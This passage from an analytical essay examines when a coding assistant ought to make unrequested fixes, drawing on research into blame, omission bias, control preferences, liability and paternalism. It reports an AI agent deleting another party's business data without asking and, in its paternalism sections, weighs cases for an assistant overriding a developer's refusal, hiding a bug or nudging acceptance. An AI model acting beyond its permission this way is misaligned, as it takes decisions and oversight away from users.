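Blaming a decision maker for a bad outcome is reasonable when the outcome reveals something about how they decided, as Baron and Hershey accept. If all we know is that a space shuttle has crashed, we have good reason to suspect that someone decided badly.

Suppose that half of all assistants are careful and do harm with 5% of their unrequested fixes, while the other half are careless and do harm with 30%. A developer doesn't know which kind they have, and the first fix goes wrong. The probability that the assistant is careless rises from 50% to

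(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.86.

A good fix is also evidence, but much weaker evidence than a bad one. It would lower the probability from 50% to 42%, and it takes about six good fixes to cancel out one bad one. A developer who reacts six times as strongly to a failure as to a success may look biased but be learning at about the right rate.

The failure is a good reason to trust the assistant less, but at the stakes of the second bug and with equal weights, the developer should still let it make fixes. The chance that the next fix does harm rises from 17.5% to about 26%, which lowers the average gain per fix from about 28 minutes to 12. Even an assistant known to be careless would save an average of 6 minutes per fix.

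If a developer already knows the risk of a fix, its outcome gives no new information about the assistant's care. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards. A red card is evidence about the mix of cards in an unfamiliar deck, but not in an ordinary deck, where the mix is already known. So if a developer knows from long experience that one fix in ten fails, it is a mistake to blame the assistant more when another one fails.

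Most users are somewhere in between, and hindsight can lead them to learn too much from one failure. As *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck* explains, people tend to see an event as more predictable once they know it happened. An accident then looks less like bad luck. After a crash, a developer might decide that any competent assistant would have foreseen the problem, and so become more than 86% sure that this one is careless.

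A failed fix may also be better evidence of carelessness than a bug left alone, because the assistant may not have seen the bug. *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment* (Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an air traffic controller who fails to warn a pilot about a collision. That controller might have been unconscious, whereas one who falsely tells the pilot that all is well leaves a recording.

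Handfield and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the gap between acts and omissions shrank substantially when omissions also left a trace. An assistant could leave such a trace by logging every problem it notices but doesn't fix. The developer would then have less reason to treat a bad fix as more revealing than inaction.

### What people think on reflection

Reflective endorsement is one test for distinguishing mistaken judgments from those that reflect a person's values. A judgment passes if the person still holds it when informed and calm. Researchers can approximate this test by showing people both versions of a story so they can see what differs.

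In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery describe two mothers who each leave a two-year-old beside a full bath for five minutes to answer the phone. Anna's son drowns, and Beth's son is still standing there when she returns. People who read only Anna's story judged her more harshly than people who read only Beth's story judged Beth. When people could compare the two, the vast majority judged the mothers equally blameworthy and their actions equally wrong. The outcome affected punishment more than it affected blame.

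Their results also suggest why the difference appears when people read only one story. People who knew the boy had drowned thought an accident had been more likely, and so judged the mother more negligent. A developer who sees only the failed fix is in a similar position.

Other experiments give more support to outcome-based judgments. In *Moral luck in investment contexts*, Max and Uhl (2023) asked people to judge investments before they knew the results. Participants who then learned that an investment had turned out badly changed their moral evaluation of it when given a chance to reconsider. *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction* also reports that outcomes affected judgments of wrongness, blame and punishment when people saw both the lucky and the unlucky case.

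However, the investment result may not show that people value luck. In Max and Uhl's first study, an executive bought complex products tied to the price of oil, and participants didn't know the odds. If the stories in the second study were similar, people could reasonably have taken a loss as a sign that the investment was reckless.

People more often keep their preference for harmful omissions after reflection. Spranca and colleagues paid people by the hour, asked for written reasons and put the acts and omissions side by side. Even so, 65% of participants rated the tennis player's omissions as less bad than his acts, and 68% did so for the witness. In a second experiment, the researchers made clear that the characters would have acted if they had needed to. Only 12 of the 35 participants who saw the intentions as equal judged an act worse, and none judged an omission worse.

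To study the question, Handfield and colleagues had 210 people play a game for real money in groups of five. Some players could press a red button that won them 40 units and took 120 from a victim. Others could pay 40 to press a green button that restored the victim's money. A bystander could then propose fines for pressing red, for failing to press green, or for both.

Afterwards, 51% of players thought it fairer to punish the harmful act, 30% thought it equally fair to punish either, and 19% thought it fairer to punish the omission. These views matched how they had punished. Players who most strongly favoured punishing acts spent an estimated 2.6 units more on punishing an act than an omission, compared with 0.6 units more for players who thought both equally fair.

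Players gave these opinions after the game, so some may have been justifying their earlier choices. They also had a reason to be lenient about omissions, because pressing green cost them money, and they profited from pressing red. An assistant doesn't give up anything of its own by fixing a bug or profit from breaking the program. People might therefore see less difference between acts and omissions when they judge an assistant.

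Baron and Ritov call omission bias a bias "because it prevents us from achieving our goals", whether or not people approve of it. This is convincing if a developer only wants to save time. But a developer who has seen that the second fix gains 42 minutes on average, and still wants the assistant to leave the code alone, may have a goal besides saving time. Spranca and colleagues concede that people might judge better overall by keeping the distinction between acts and omissions than by trying to weigh consequences each time, although they think this unlikely.

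### Where the mistake is most likely

Suppose a developer has logged 200 unrequested fixes with the same stakes as the second bug. Of these, 180 worked and 20 failed, saving the developer 140 hours overall. The log also lists bugs that the assistant noticed and left alone, some of which later wasted an afternoon. The developer shrugs those off but is furious when the next fix fails.

This anger is very likely a mistake. The failure is consistent with the failure rate the developer already knew, and it reveals no new carelessness. The developer gets all the savings, bears all the losses, and can see what has happened when the assistant stayed silent. If the developer would have approved the fix beforehand, and agrees the next morning that it was a good bet, the extra blame is unjustified by the developer's own standards.

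The same anger could be justified if the details were different. A new user has no log to judge the assistant by, so one failure should change their opinion of it a great deal. A developer may be angry on behalf of their customers. Someone who had told the assistant not to touch that file would have reason to complain even if the fix had worked.

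## What legitimate interests can the same judgments protect?

A developer could know the odds exactly, fully account for luck, and still want an assistant to count harm it causes more heavily than harm it allows. When an assistant changes a developer's code, it affects more than their time. They lose a decision that was theirs to make, may have to answer for the result, know their own program a little less well, and never agreed to any of it. If these are real drawbacks, harsher blame for acting partly reflects a reasonable preference, and an assistant that ignores them overestimates how much its help is worth.

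### Keeping the decision

A developer's interest in control can lead them to object even to a good fix. It is hard to show that people value control itself, though, because those who keep a decision usually also expect to decide well. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) separated the two motives in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. They let participants keep a decision or delegate it, and found the terms on which each participant was indifferent between the two. Keeping and delegating each amounted to a gamble, and participants later valued the same gambles with no decision attached. If a participant now valued the delegation gamble more highly than the other, the difference was the amount they had been giving up in order to decide. The large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond its practical benefit.

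Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, had participants bet on either themselves or a partner answering a quiz question correctly. Participants also estimated how likely each answer was to be right. If they had only wanted to maximise their winnings, these estimates would have led them to bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They actually did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

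People varied a great deal, though. In an earlier version of the study, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) calculated how much money each of the 69 participants whose choices followed a consistent rule would give up to bet on themselves. On their more conservative calculation, 45 would give up nothing, 18 would pay to bet on themselves, and 6 would pay to avoid it. The 18 would give up about $3 on average, when the average bet was worth about $8. When participants thought one answer was more than 20 percentage points likelier to be right, they nearly always backed it, whoever gave it.

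Fixing the second bug saves 42 minutes on average. A developer who valued control as much as the average participant would give up 3 to 6 of those minutes to make the decision themselves, and one who valued it as much as the 18 did would give up about 16.

These figures may not carry over to coding assistants. Betting on your own quiz answer is different from deciding what happens to your code, and some participants may simply have disliked depending on a stranger. Owens and colleagues tested for this dislike by telling some participants more about their partner's ability. Among those told the most, the overall excess of bets on oneself almost disappeared, but the average amount that individuals would give up did not fall. Developers who use coding agents have also already chosen to hand over many decisions, so they may value control less than most people do.

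People may need only a small amount of control. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites research in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted outcomes far better than they could, unless they could slightly influence the prediction. An assistant might therefore satisfy most of the developer's interest in control by offering the fix and letting them approve or adjust it, though the offer could still threaten their sense of competence. This interest is a much stronger reason to ask before acting than to say nothing.

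As before, the interest in control counts towards k, the fixed penalty for unrequested help, and not λ.

### Answering for the result

Nobody can sue or dismiss an AI assistant, so an employer, client or court will look for a person or company to hold responsible. When an unrequested fix breaks the program, the developer has to explain a change they may not understand. When an old bug does the damage, the blame may fall on whoever wrote it. The same 120-minute loss could therefore be worse for the developer if the assistant caused it than if an old bug did.

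Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, studied who bears the fault when an AI system cannot. They asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in two of four imaginary cases. In one case, a restaurant owner shares a server with a neighbour who runs an electronics shop. The restaurant owner gives an AI agent the password and asks it to fix his slow website. The server is full, so the agent, without asking, deletes ordering data more than a week old. Most of the data belongs to the neighbour, who loses $100,000.

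Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

About 36% of participants had given the AI some fault in at least one case. In the server case, one participant gave it 65% of the fault because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Participants gave the AI some fault in 97 judgments across the four cases. In 73% of these, some of the AI's share went to the user, the victim or both rather than to the company. The user's share rose noticeably in 48 of the 97.

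How often fault shifts to users depends on how one counts. Three participants began with the same division for a case about a leaked manuscript, with 10% for the author, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. They then divided the AI's 15 points differently:

| Division after removing the AI | Author | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
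| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| The author and user take more than that | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The 73% figure includes divisions like the last two. If only those like the last one count, the figure is 27%, and the user took on extra fault in 16 of 95 judgments (about one in six). If an agent deletes a developer's own files, the developer would be both the user and the victim, and would lose out in both roles.

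These results support the worry that users will have to answer for what an agent did, but they don't give a value for λ. Most participants assigned the AI no fault, so they had none to pass on to the user. No participant judged a version in which the agent noticed that the server was full and did nothing. Participants also answered alone, whereas real jurors discuss a case before deciding.

Developers may also have to answer for what the assistant leaves undone. If its log shows that it found the second bug and didn't fix it, a client may ask why nobody acted on the warning. Accountability raises λ only if employers, clients and courts treat bad changes more harshly than ignored warnings.

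They may do so because they have omission bias themselves. Even then, the consequences for the developer are real, so an assistant that works for the developer should count them. But it would be protecting the developer from other people's mistakes, and it would have less need to do so if those people changed their rules. Nguyen and colleagues discuss arguments that a company should take on all of its AI's share of the fault, as an employer does for an employee. They also note that the EU applies strict liability to AI products released on or after 9 December 2026, so a victim need not prove the company was careless. Where such rules move losses from users to companies, users have less reason to want a high λ.

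### Knowing what has changed

Developers keep track of their recent changes and check those first when something breaks. An unrequested fix by an assistant makes that approach less reliable, because the developer may spend an hour on their own changes before thinking of the assistant's.

The 120 minutes lost to a bad fix cover tracing and undoing it. Afterwards, the developer may want to check whether the assistant changed anything else, and may have to tell colleagues what happened. If this takes another 120 minutes, the total loss is 240 minutes, which has the same effect in the threshold rule as a λ of 2. The time spent reading and understanding a fix belongs in k, because the developer spends it whether or not the fix fails.

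There is little direct evidence of how much surprise adds to the loss, because no study seems to have compared the same failure after an expected change and after an unexpected one.

If the assistant says nothing about the second bug and the bug later causes trouble, that will also surprise the developer, who will have to find it, check for others like it and explain it to the same colleagues. If this work adds as much to the loss from silence as to the loss from a bad fix, λ goes back to 1.

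The assistant can also do some of the extra work itself, for example by saving the fix as a separate change with a note on what it altered and how to undo it. If this cut the extra work after a bad fix from 120 minutes to 30, λ would fall from 2 to 1.25. So predictability is mainly a reason to report changes clearly, and only sometimes a reason not to make them.

### Help that nobody agreed to

Under English law, if someone repairs your roof unasked while you are away and then sends you a bill, you traditionally owe nothing. In *Falcke v Scottish Imperial Insurance Co* (1886), a dispute over premiums that someone had paid on an insurance policy, Lord Justice Bowen said that "liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs". Lawyers call someone who interferes without good reason an officious intermeddler. In *Officiousness*, Hope contrasts Roman law with the view that such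 a person can incur liabilities by interfering but will gain hardly any rights.

Judges have also tried to protect people's freedom to decide what a service is worth to them. In *Benedetti v Sawiris* (2013), members of the UK Supreme Court suggested that a court could reduce the payment for a service if the recipient valued it at less than the market price. Mondaq's *Who says I've been enriched* explains that the recipient might have bought it only at a discount, or not at all. An assistant may similarly overestimate the value of fixing the second bug if it expects the fix to save 60 minutes but the developer plans to delete that part of the program next week.

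Legal systems that draw on Roman law, such as those of France and Germany, are more generous to helpers. They recognise *negotiorum gestio*, the management of another person's affairs without a mandate. In FindLaw's example, someone who repairs storm damage to a neighbour's house while the neighbour is abroad can recover the costs.

The helper takes on duties in return, and good intentions don't remove them. Jansen (2012), in *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)*, describes duties to take care, keep the owner informed and account for what was done. In most European systems, the owner can claim for mismanagement whether or not stepping in was justified, but the helper can claim expenses only if it was.

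The German Civil Code's *Agency without specific authorisation* has a rule that resembles a blame weight. Helpers must act in the owner's interests, taking into account the owner's real or presumed wishes. A helper who should have realised that the owner would not want any intervention must pay for the resulting damage, even if they were not otherwise at fault. Someone who left the property alone would not normally owe anything.

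The two traditions are closer than they first appear. FindLaw notes that doctors who give emergency treatment to unconscious patients often recover a reasonable fee. Sheehan (2006) argues in *Negotiorum Gestio* that English law has its own version of the doctrine, which lets some helpers recover their expenses but holds careless ones liable. Jansen says that under civil law, nobody needs to tolerate an intervention that is useful but not strictly necessary.

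Jansen attributes to economists one explanation of *negotiorum gestio*, that it supplies the contract the two people would have made if agreeing one had been practical. This fits the case where the program goes out to customers at six and the developer wakes at eight. Like the neighbour in the example of the storm-damaged house, the assistant can reasonably act as the developer would probably wish. If the developer is at their desk, the fix is merely useful and the assistant can ask. Consent therefore supports a stronger presumption against acting when the user is available, or when the assistant has reason to think they would object.

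However, an assistant is not much like a stranger who repairs a roof, because the developer chose to use it and gave it access to the code. It doesn't charge for each good deed, although the developer may pay for the computing time. Many of the legal rules exist to stop people from having to pay for things they didn't order, and that reason is weaker here. Judges could have omission bias too, so the age of a rule against meddling doesn't prove it is wise.

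### How much of λ these interests explain

The threshold rule can include these interests. Suppose that checking and explaining double the real cost of a bad fix, so λ is 2, and that any unrequested change costs the developer 15 minutes' worth of lost control, so k is 15. The assistant should then fix the second bug if

60p − 240(1 − p) > 15,

which means that p must exceed 0.85.

| What the assistant counts | λ | k | p must exceed | Value of the fix at p = 0.9 |
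|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved and lost | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | +42 minutes |
| Checking and explaining as well | 2 | 0 | 0.80 | +30 minutes |
| Lost control as well | 2 | 15 | 0.85 | +15 minutes |
| Lost control, with the user's full blame weight | 6 | 15 | 0.94 | −33 minutes |

A benefit-calibrated assistant also has to count harm to these interests, because it is a real loss to the user. At p = 0.9, counting it reduces the value of the fix from 42 minutes to 15, but the assistant should still make the fix. The interests therefore justify a threshold higher than the original 0.67, but they don't by themselves justify setting initiative by users' blame.

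If the developer's blame implies a λ of 6, these interests explain two of the six units. Each unit is worth 12 minutes on this bug, since there is a one-in-ten chance of losing 120 minutes. The four unexplained units therefore subtract 48 minutes, turning a gain of 15 minutes into a loss of 33.

These numbers are illustrative and will differ between developers. A developer who would give up more than 30 minutes to keep control has good reason to refuse the fix even with a λ of 2. Researchers who looked only at whether the developer wanted this fix could mistake a large k for a large λ.

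They could avoid this by first asking about fixes that are certain to work. If the developer wants such a fix made unasked only when it saves at least 15 minutes, k is 15. If the same developer wants the second bug fixed only when p is above 0.94, λ is 6.

### Could any bias count as a preference?

One worry is that this approach can excuse anything. Suppose a developer refuses a fix that is still worth 15 minutes after counting every interest so far. Someone defending the refusal can always say that this developer must value control more than that, or add another interest. They could even describe omission bias itself as a preference for not having caused the harm.

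The distinction matters because, as Owens and colleagues point out, money lost through mistaken beliefs is easy to see as a reduction in welfare, but it isn't clear that money given up for control is.

Even an experiment designed to separate the two can leave doubt. In the 2012 version of Owens and colleagues' study, most participants saw their own probability estimates beside each bet. Those who made no estimates and saw only the questions bet on themselves about five percentage points more often, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Owens and colleagues think that the visible estimates discouraged people from expressing a real desire for control. But people may also want less control once they see what it costs, in which case some of the apparent preference came from not noticing the cost.

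One way to tell a preference for control from an error is to vary how much people must give up for it. In the same study, 69 of 84 participants chose as if they had a fixed limit on what they would give up for control. A developer with a real interest in control should likewise accept more unrequested fixes as the savings grow. Their answers should also stay about the same when a researcher describes the choice differently, for example by calling silence "a decision to leave the bug in". If λ drops from 6 to 2 because of the wording, the higher figure is a poor guide to what the developer wants.

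Researchers could also remove the reason for the preference. If developers give failed fixes extra weight because they fear having to answer for them, λ should fall when their employer promises not to hold them responsible for changes that an assistant made unasked. Clear labels and an easy way to undo each change should reduce the part of λ that comes from surprise, and a chance to veto changes before they take effect should reduce k. Researchers could measure how much each interest contributes by randomly assigning developers to these arrangements, but nobody appears to have done this.

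If λ stayed at 6 under all these arrangements, the interests in accountability and predictability would not explain it well. The developer might still have another good reason, such as protecting customers. Researchers could test that in the same way, by checking whether the developer's λ is lower for a program that nobody else uses.

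## Is acting against a user's biased judgment paternalistic?

Suppose a developer's blame implies a λ of 6, but the work of checking and explaining a failed fix justifies a λ of only 2, and the rest comes from omission bias. Counting lost control as well, the second fix is worth 15 minutes to the developer, but by the developer's own weights it loses 33 minutes. An assistant that makes the fix puts its own view of the developer's interests ahead of the developer's. Whether that is paternalistic depends largely on what the developer has said.

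### Silence, expected objections and refusals

The assistant might make the fix in any of three situations:

- **Silence:** The developer has said nothing about unrequested fixes, and the assistant has no reason to expect an objection.
- **Expected objection:** The developer has said nothing, but the assistant predicts that the developer would say no if asked.
- **Refusal:** The developer has said "leave everything else alone".

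In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin suggests that someone acts paternalistically towards another person if they

1. interfere with that person's liberty or autonomy,
2. do so without the person's consent, and
3. do so only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

The fix meets the second condition in all three situations, because acting without consent includes acting without the person's knowledge. It also meets the third, unless the assistant has some other reason, such as protecting the program's customers. It is harder to tell whether the fix interferes with the developer's liberty or autonomy.

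Fixing a bug unasked may not be paternalistic if the developer has said nothing about it. Dworkin's clear cases of interference include threatening force, lying and withholding information that someone has a right to have. An assistant that saves the fix as a separate change, with a note, does none of these, and the developer can discard the change and keep the bug. The fix is more like a warning label on cigarettes, which Dworkin says doesn't interfere with smokers' liberty or autonomy. Overwriting live records while the developer sleeps is different, because the developer can no longer choose to keep the old ones.

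Still, Dworkin calls this condition the trickiest of the three. He describes a father who doubts one child's financial sense and leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. The father doesn't seem to interfere with the child's liberty, partly because the child has no legal claim to the money. A developer does have a claim to their own code, so even a fix that is easy to undo might count as a small interference.

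The case for calling the fix paternalistic is much stronger when the assistant expects an objection. It could let the developer decide, but it doesn't ask because it expects an answer it considers wrong. However, a developer who would be furious about a failed fix might still have agreed to it beforehand, since people distinguish acts from omissions more when they assign blame than when they make decisions. Past anger is therefore weak evidence that the developer would refuse.

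Making a fix the developer has refused is plainly paternalistic if the assistant does it for the developer's own good. Doing it to protect customers might not be paternalistic, but it would still be overreach.

Holding back can be paternalistic too, because Dworkin's definition covers omissions. If the assistant hides the second bug because it thinks the developer would worry or attempt a bad repair, it is withholding information for the developer's own good, and the developer arguably has a right to that information. An assistant that hides the bug only to avoid blame isn't being paternalistic, but it leaves the developer just as badly informed.

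### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism is not always wrong. John Stuart Mill imagined a person about to walk across a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese, a soft paternalist would stop him by force, but only to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist would let him. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then.

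The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended soft paternalism, the view that when people are not acting fully voluntarily, others may give them information or point out flaws in their reasoning, but must respect the choice if it then becomes voluntary. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, similarly describes soft paternalism as holding that restricting someone's action is justifiable only if they did not choose it in a substantially voluntary way.

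On Feinberg's view, an assistant may answer a refusal by explaining that nine in ten such fixes work and that leaving the bug also does harm. If the developer still says no, the assistant must leave the bug alone. A developer who has heard the odds and the case for the fix is choosing about as voluntarily as people ordinarily do, even if omission bias affects the choice. If such a bias were enough to make a choice involuntary, soft paternalism would permit nearly as much as hard paternalism.

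A developer who is asleep when the program is released at six is more like the person at the bridge, because the assistant can't explain anything in time. Delaying the release until the developer wakes would be the closest equivalent to holding someone back. But that might lose more time than the bug would, and the developer didn't ask for it either. If the developer refused such fixes knowing that the program would be released overnight, that refusal already covers this case.

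Philosophers also distinguish interfering with how people pursue their goals from interfering with the goals themselves. A weak paternalist would make people wear seatbelts if they prefer safety to convenience. A strong paternalist would also make motorcyclists wear helmets even if they truly prefer the wind in their hair to safety. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* draws a related distinction between judgments that are mistaken by the person's own standards and judgments mistaken only by someone else's.

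A developer who cares only about saving time but refuses the second fix is defeating their own goal. Weak paternalism could justify overriding that refusal, but not the refusal of a developer who wants to understand every line of the program. Both developers might just say "no", leaving the assistant to guess their goals, and if it guessed wrong, it would be imposing its own.

Many Kantians would reject overriding either developer, because they think people must respect an adult's decisions even when those decisions are mistaken. Consequentialists would weigh the benefit against the harm, but they too should often respect a refusal. Losing control after saying no is probably worse than losing it after saying nothing, and that harm could outweigh the 30 minutes the fix is otherwise worth.

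### Whose standard of benefit?

So far, the assistant has been trying to do what is good for the developer, which can be defined in several ways. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists possible targets for an AI system. It could follow a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, or the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed. It could also aim at their wellbeing or at what is morally right.

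These targets can conflict even over whether to fix a single extra bug. An assistant that follows the literal instruction fixes only the first bug. If the developer explained that a customer will try the program tomorrow, the intention behind the request might cover the second bug as well. The developer's history of rejecting similar fixes might reveal a λ of 6, in which case the assistant should leave the second bug alone. If the developer would have a λ of 2 when informed, the assistant should fix it.

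Wellbeing is harder to apply. If it means time saved, the assistant should make the fix. If it includes making one's own decisions, as Mill thought, the answer depends on how much making this decision matters compared with saving 30 minutes.

In their book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed the widely used test that a policy should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". They say that people often make bad decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The test therefore depends on people's own goals, but not necessarily on what they choose.

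It is not always clear which judgment counts. Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, distinguishes between people who already have clear preferences, people with self-control problems, and people who would be content with more than one outcome. A developer who only wants to save time belongs in the first group. Another developer might be equally content whether or not the assistant made the fix, in which case the "as judged by themselves" test favors neither outcome. Sugden (2018), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of their test.

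### Setting aside mistaken choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer a more exact method, which relies on people's actual choices as far as possible. It has two steps:

1. Discard choices that a person made while misunderstanding the options.
2. Among the remaining choices, treat one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the choices conflict, leave the question open.

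One example of a mistake is an American visitor to Britain who looks left and steps into traffic coming from the right. The visitor's step is not evidence of wanting to be hit. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, argues that a choice is mistaken only if the person misunderstands the options and chooses differently when they understand them. The second condition is needed because people can make the right decision for the wrong reason.

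Suppose the developer refuses the second fix without realising that the bug could cause trouble, but accepts the fix after learning of the risk. The method discards the refusal, and the fix is better for the developer.

Now suppose the developer understands both risks. If the assistant describes silence as "a decision to leave the bug in", the developer answers as if λ were 2. If it describes the fix as "a change to working code", the developer answers as if λ were 6. Neither answer rests on a misunderstanding, so both count. When lost control is included, the threshold is 0.85 for λ = 2 and 0.94 for λ = 6. The method therefore favours the fix when p is above 0.94, leaving the bug when p is below 0.85, and neither when p is in between, as it is at 0.9.

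Bernheim distinguishes people's judgments about what they value for its own sake from their judgments about how to get it, and argues that behavioural research has discredited only some of the second kind. This limits how much of λ an assistant can dismiss as bias. A developer who forgets that silence can do harm is misjudging how to save time, but one who remembers this and still minds a loss more because the assistant caused it may be expressing a value. Bernheim sees no objective basis for overruling judgments of that kind.

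The developer could try to settle this by deciding, while calm, which of their own judgments should count. Bernheim and Rangel doubt that this helps. A choice about one's choices is just another choice made at a particular time, and ranking it above the others would need its own justification. A calm developer might underestimate how much a failure will hurt. Bernheim also rejects using regret to identify mistakes, because that arbitrarily favours how people see things afterwards. These are problems for reflective endorsement, though calm reflection can still help people notice factual errors.

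The method handles control less well. Bernheim and Rangel designed it for a planner who chooses on someone else's behalf, so they usually ignore who does the choosing. If they counted it, "a fix I chose" and "a fix the planner chose" would be different options, and the person's own choices would not guide the planner. But a developer who wants to decide what happens to their code cares about that difference. An assistant can partly avoid the problem by asking whether the developer wants it to make such fixes on its own initiative.

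### Is there an error-free preference to find?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that removing a person's errors reveals what the person really wants. They argue that this idea treats each of us as a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside a psychological shell.

One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who already had a mug typically wanted $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Already owning a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much. But that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

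They also imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. If Joe had perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control, he would know how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine how he should weigh health against enjoyment. Similarly, a developer who made no reasoning errors would know that the second fix saves 42 minutes on average, but might still have no settled view on how much worse it is for an assistant to cause a loss than to allow one.

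Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are easier. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, we can reasonably assume that customers would rather pay less. The case of a developer who cares only about time is similar, because anyone can rank the options by the minutes they save.

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, agrees with part of the objection. It is psychologically implausible that people already have error-free preferences in their heads. If these preferences are instead what people would want in ideal conditions, they may not reflect what people care about now. Someone who knew everything might have no desire to read, but that doesn't make reading pointless for the rest of us. Likewise, a developer who fully understood the program might not mind unreviewed changes, but the real developer reviews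 changes to understand it.

Thoma nevertheless thinks that Bernheim and Rangel's method still works. People can have real concerns, such as wanting the program to work, without a complete ranking of every option, and the method allows for such gaps. Bernheim likewise denies that his approach needs "true preferences", since people may form an overall judgment only when they have to choose. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that economists can explain what purifying preferences means without supposing an inner chooser, by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. Sugden (2021) still maintains that most behavioural work on welfare implicitly relies on an inner chooser.

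For an assistant, the dispute is mostly about values rather than facts. Even Infante and colleagues accept that people can be wrong about prices, so an assistant can reasonably correct a developer's beliefs about how often fixes fail. It has much less reason to decide that the developer's real λ is 2.

Sugden's alternative does not require finding λ. As Thoma explains it, people become better off when they gain options without losing any. A prepared fix that the developer can accept or ignore meets this test, apart from the attention it takes, but a fix that the assistant has already applied irreversibly does not.

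### What the standards recommend

Suppose again that the program goes out at six, the developer is asleep, and p is 0.9. The standards give different advice:

| Standard | The developer has said nothing | The developer has refused such fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed preferences | Leave the bug, unless the request implied fixing it | Leave the bug |
| Revealed preferences (λ = 6) | Leave the bug | Leave the bug |
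| Informed preferences (λ = 2) | Fix it | Fix it if the refusal rests on an error |
| Wellbeing, measured in time | Fix it | Fix it |
| Bernheim and Rangel's method | No answer if informed choices conflict | No answer if informed choices conflict |
| Sugden's test | Prepare a fix but don't apply it | Prepare a fix but don't apply it |

Overriding a developer's refusal can serve both their informed preferences and their wellbeing, but knowing what would benefit someone doesn't by itself give an assistant the authority to do it. The philosopher Daniel Hausman accepts error-corrected preferences as a measure of welfare, but has serious reservations about using nudges to satisfy them. An assistant could similarly use informed preferences to decide which fixes to propose, and still treat a refusal as binding. When the developer has said nothing and can't answer, informed preferences are a better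 reason to act, because there is no decision to override.

An assistant could also obey every refusal while making refusals less likely. It might say that it will apply the fix at five o'clock unless the developer objects, or mention that nine in ten fixes work but not that one in ten breaks something. Thaler and Sunstein would call these nudges, because they change how a choice appears without removing any options. Dworkin doubts that nudges are generally paternalistic in his sense, but some work by exploiting the biases that the assistant claims to correct. The assistant could avoid this by giving both figures. It could also be open about its default, and this might not make the default less effective. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well when people knew why it had been chosen.

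### What people accept

People often want more guidance than a list of options. *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020) reports six experiments with 3,867 participants. In the first, 196 people imagined choosing between two medical procedures. The doctor explained that both had risks, then either recommended one or left the choice to the patient. On seven-point scales, participants rated the doctor who recommended one as more competent (5.08 versus 4.68) and more helpful (4.58 versus 4.04). They rated the two doctors about equally ethical.

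Whether or not participants had asked what to do, they rated a doctor who gave a recommendation as more helpful than one who left the choice to them. When people compared the two doctors directly, 67.5% chose the one who gave a recommendation. But in the last experiment, where 805 people chose between two real raffles, recommendations did not change people's opinion of the adviser on average. They improved it only when people found the choice difficult.

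Kassirer and colleagues call these recommendations paternalistic, but Dworkin's definition probably wouldn't cover them, because the client still makes the decision. The results are a reason for an assistant to say "I would fix this", at least when the decision is hard, but they are not evidence that people want it to make the fix itself.

People may also want less guidance from an AI than from a person. In *Autonomy or Guidance*, Wiesenfeld and Nov studied advice about health and finance. *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI* reports that their participants preferred a human expert to give options with a recommendation, but an AI to give only the options. So the preference that Kassirer and colleagues found might not extend to assistants. Wiesenfeld and Nov also note that many people use AI agents that make decisions for them, even though the participants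 preferred to keep control.

Mihale-Wilson (2025), in *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, asked 305 participants directly about AI that takes the initiative in 23 everyday situations. They broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous action, even though they did not always think it reduced their autonomy. This suggests that users may dislike an unrequested fix that isn't paternalistic in Dworkin's sense, so a developer may not want a fix even if it leaves their autonomy intact.

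Most people also do not override someone else's mistake. *VoxEu Column on Paternalistic Preferences* (Urban, 2025) describes an experiment by Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues with 14,000 participants in the United States. Participants watched other people choose between a safe payment and a gamble, some of whom misunderstood the odds and wrongly favoured the gamble. More than 85% of participants gave these people the correct information when they could, but only about a third removed the gamble when given that option instead. This resembles Feinberg's view, although the participants were deciding for other people, not saying what they would accept themselves.

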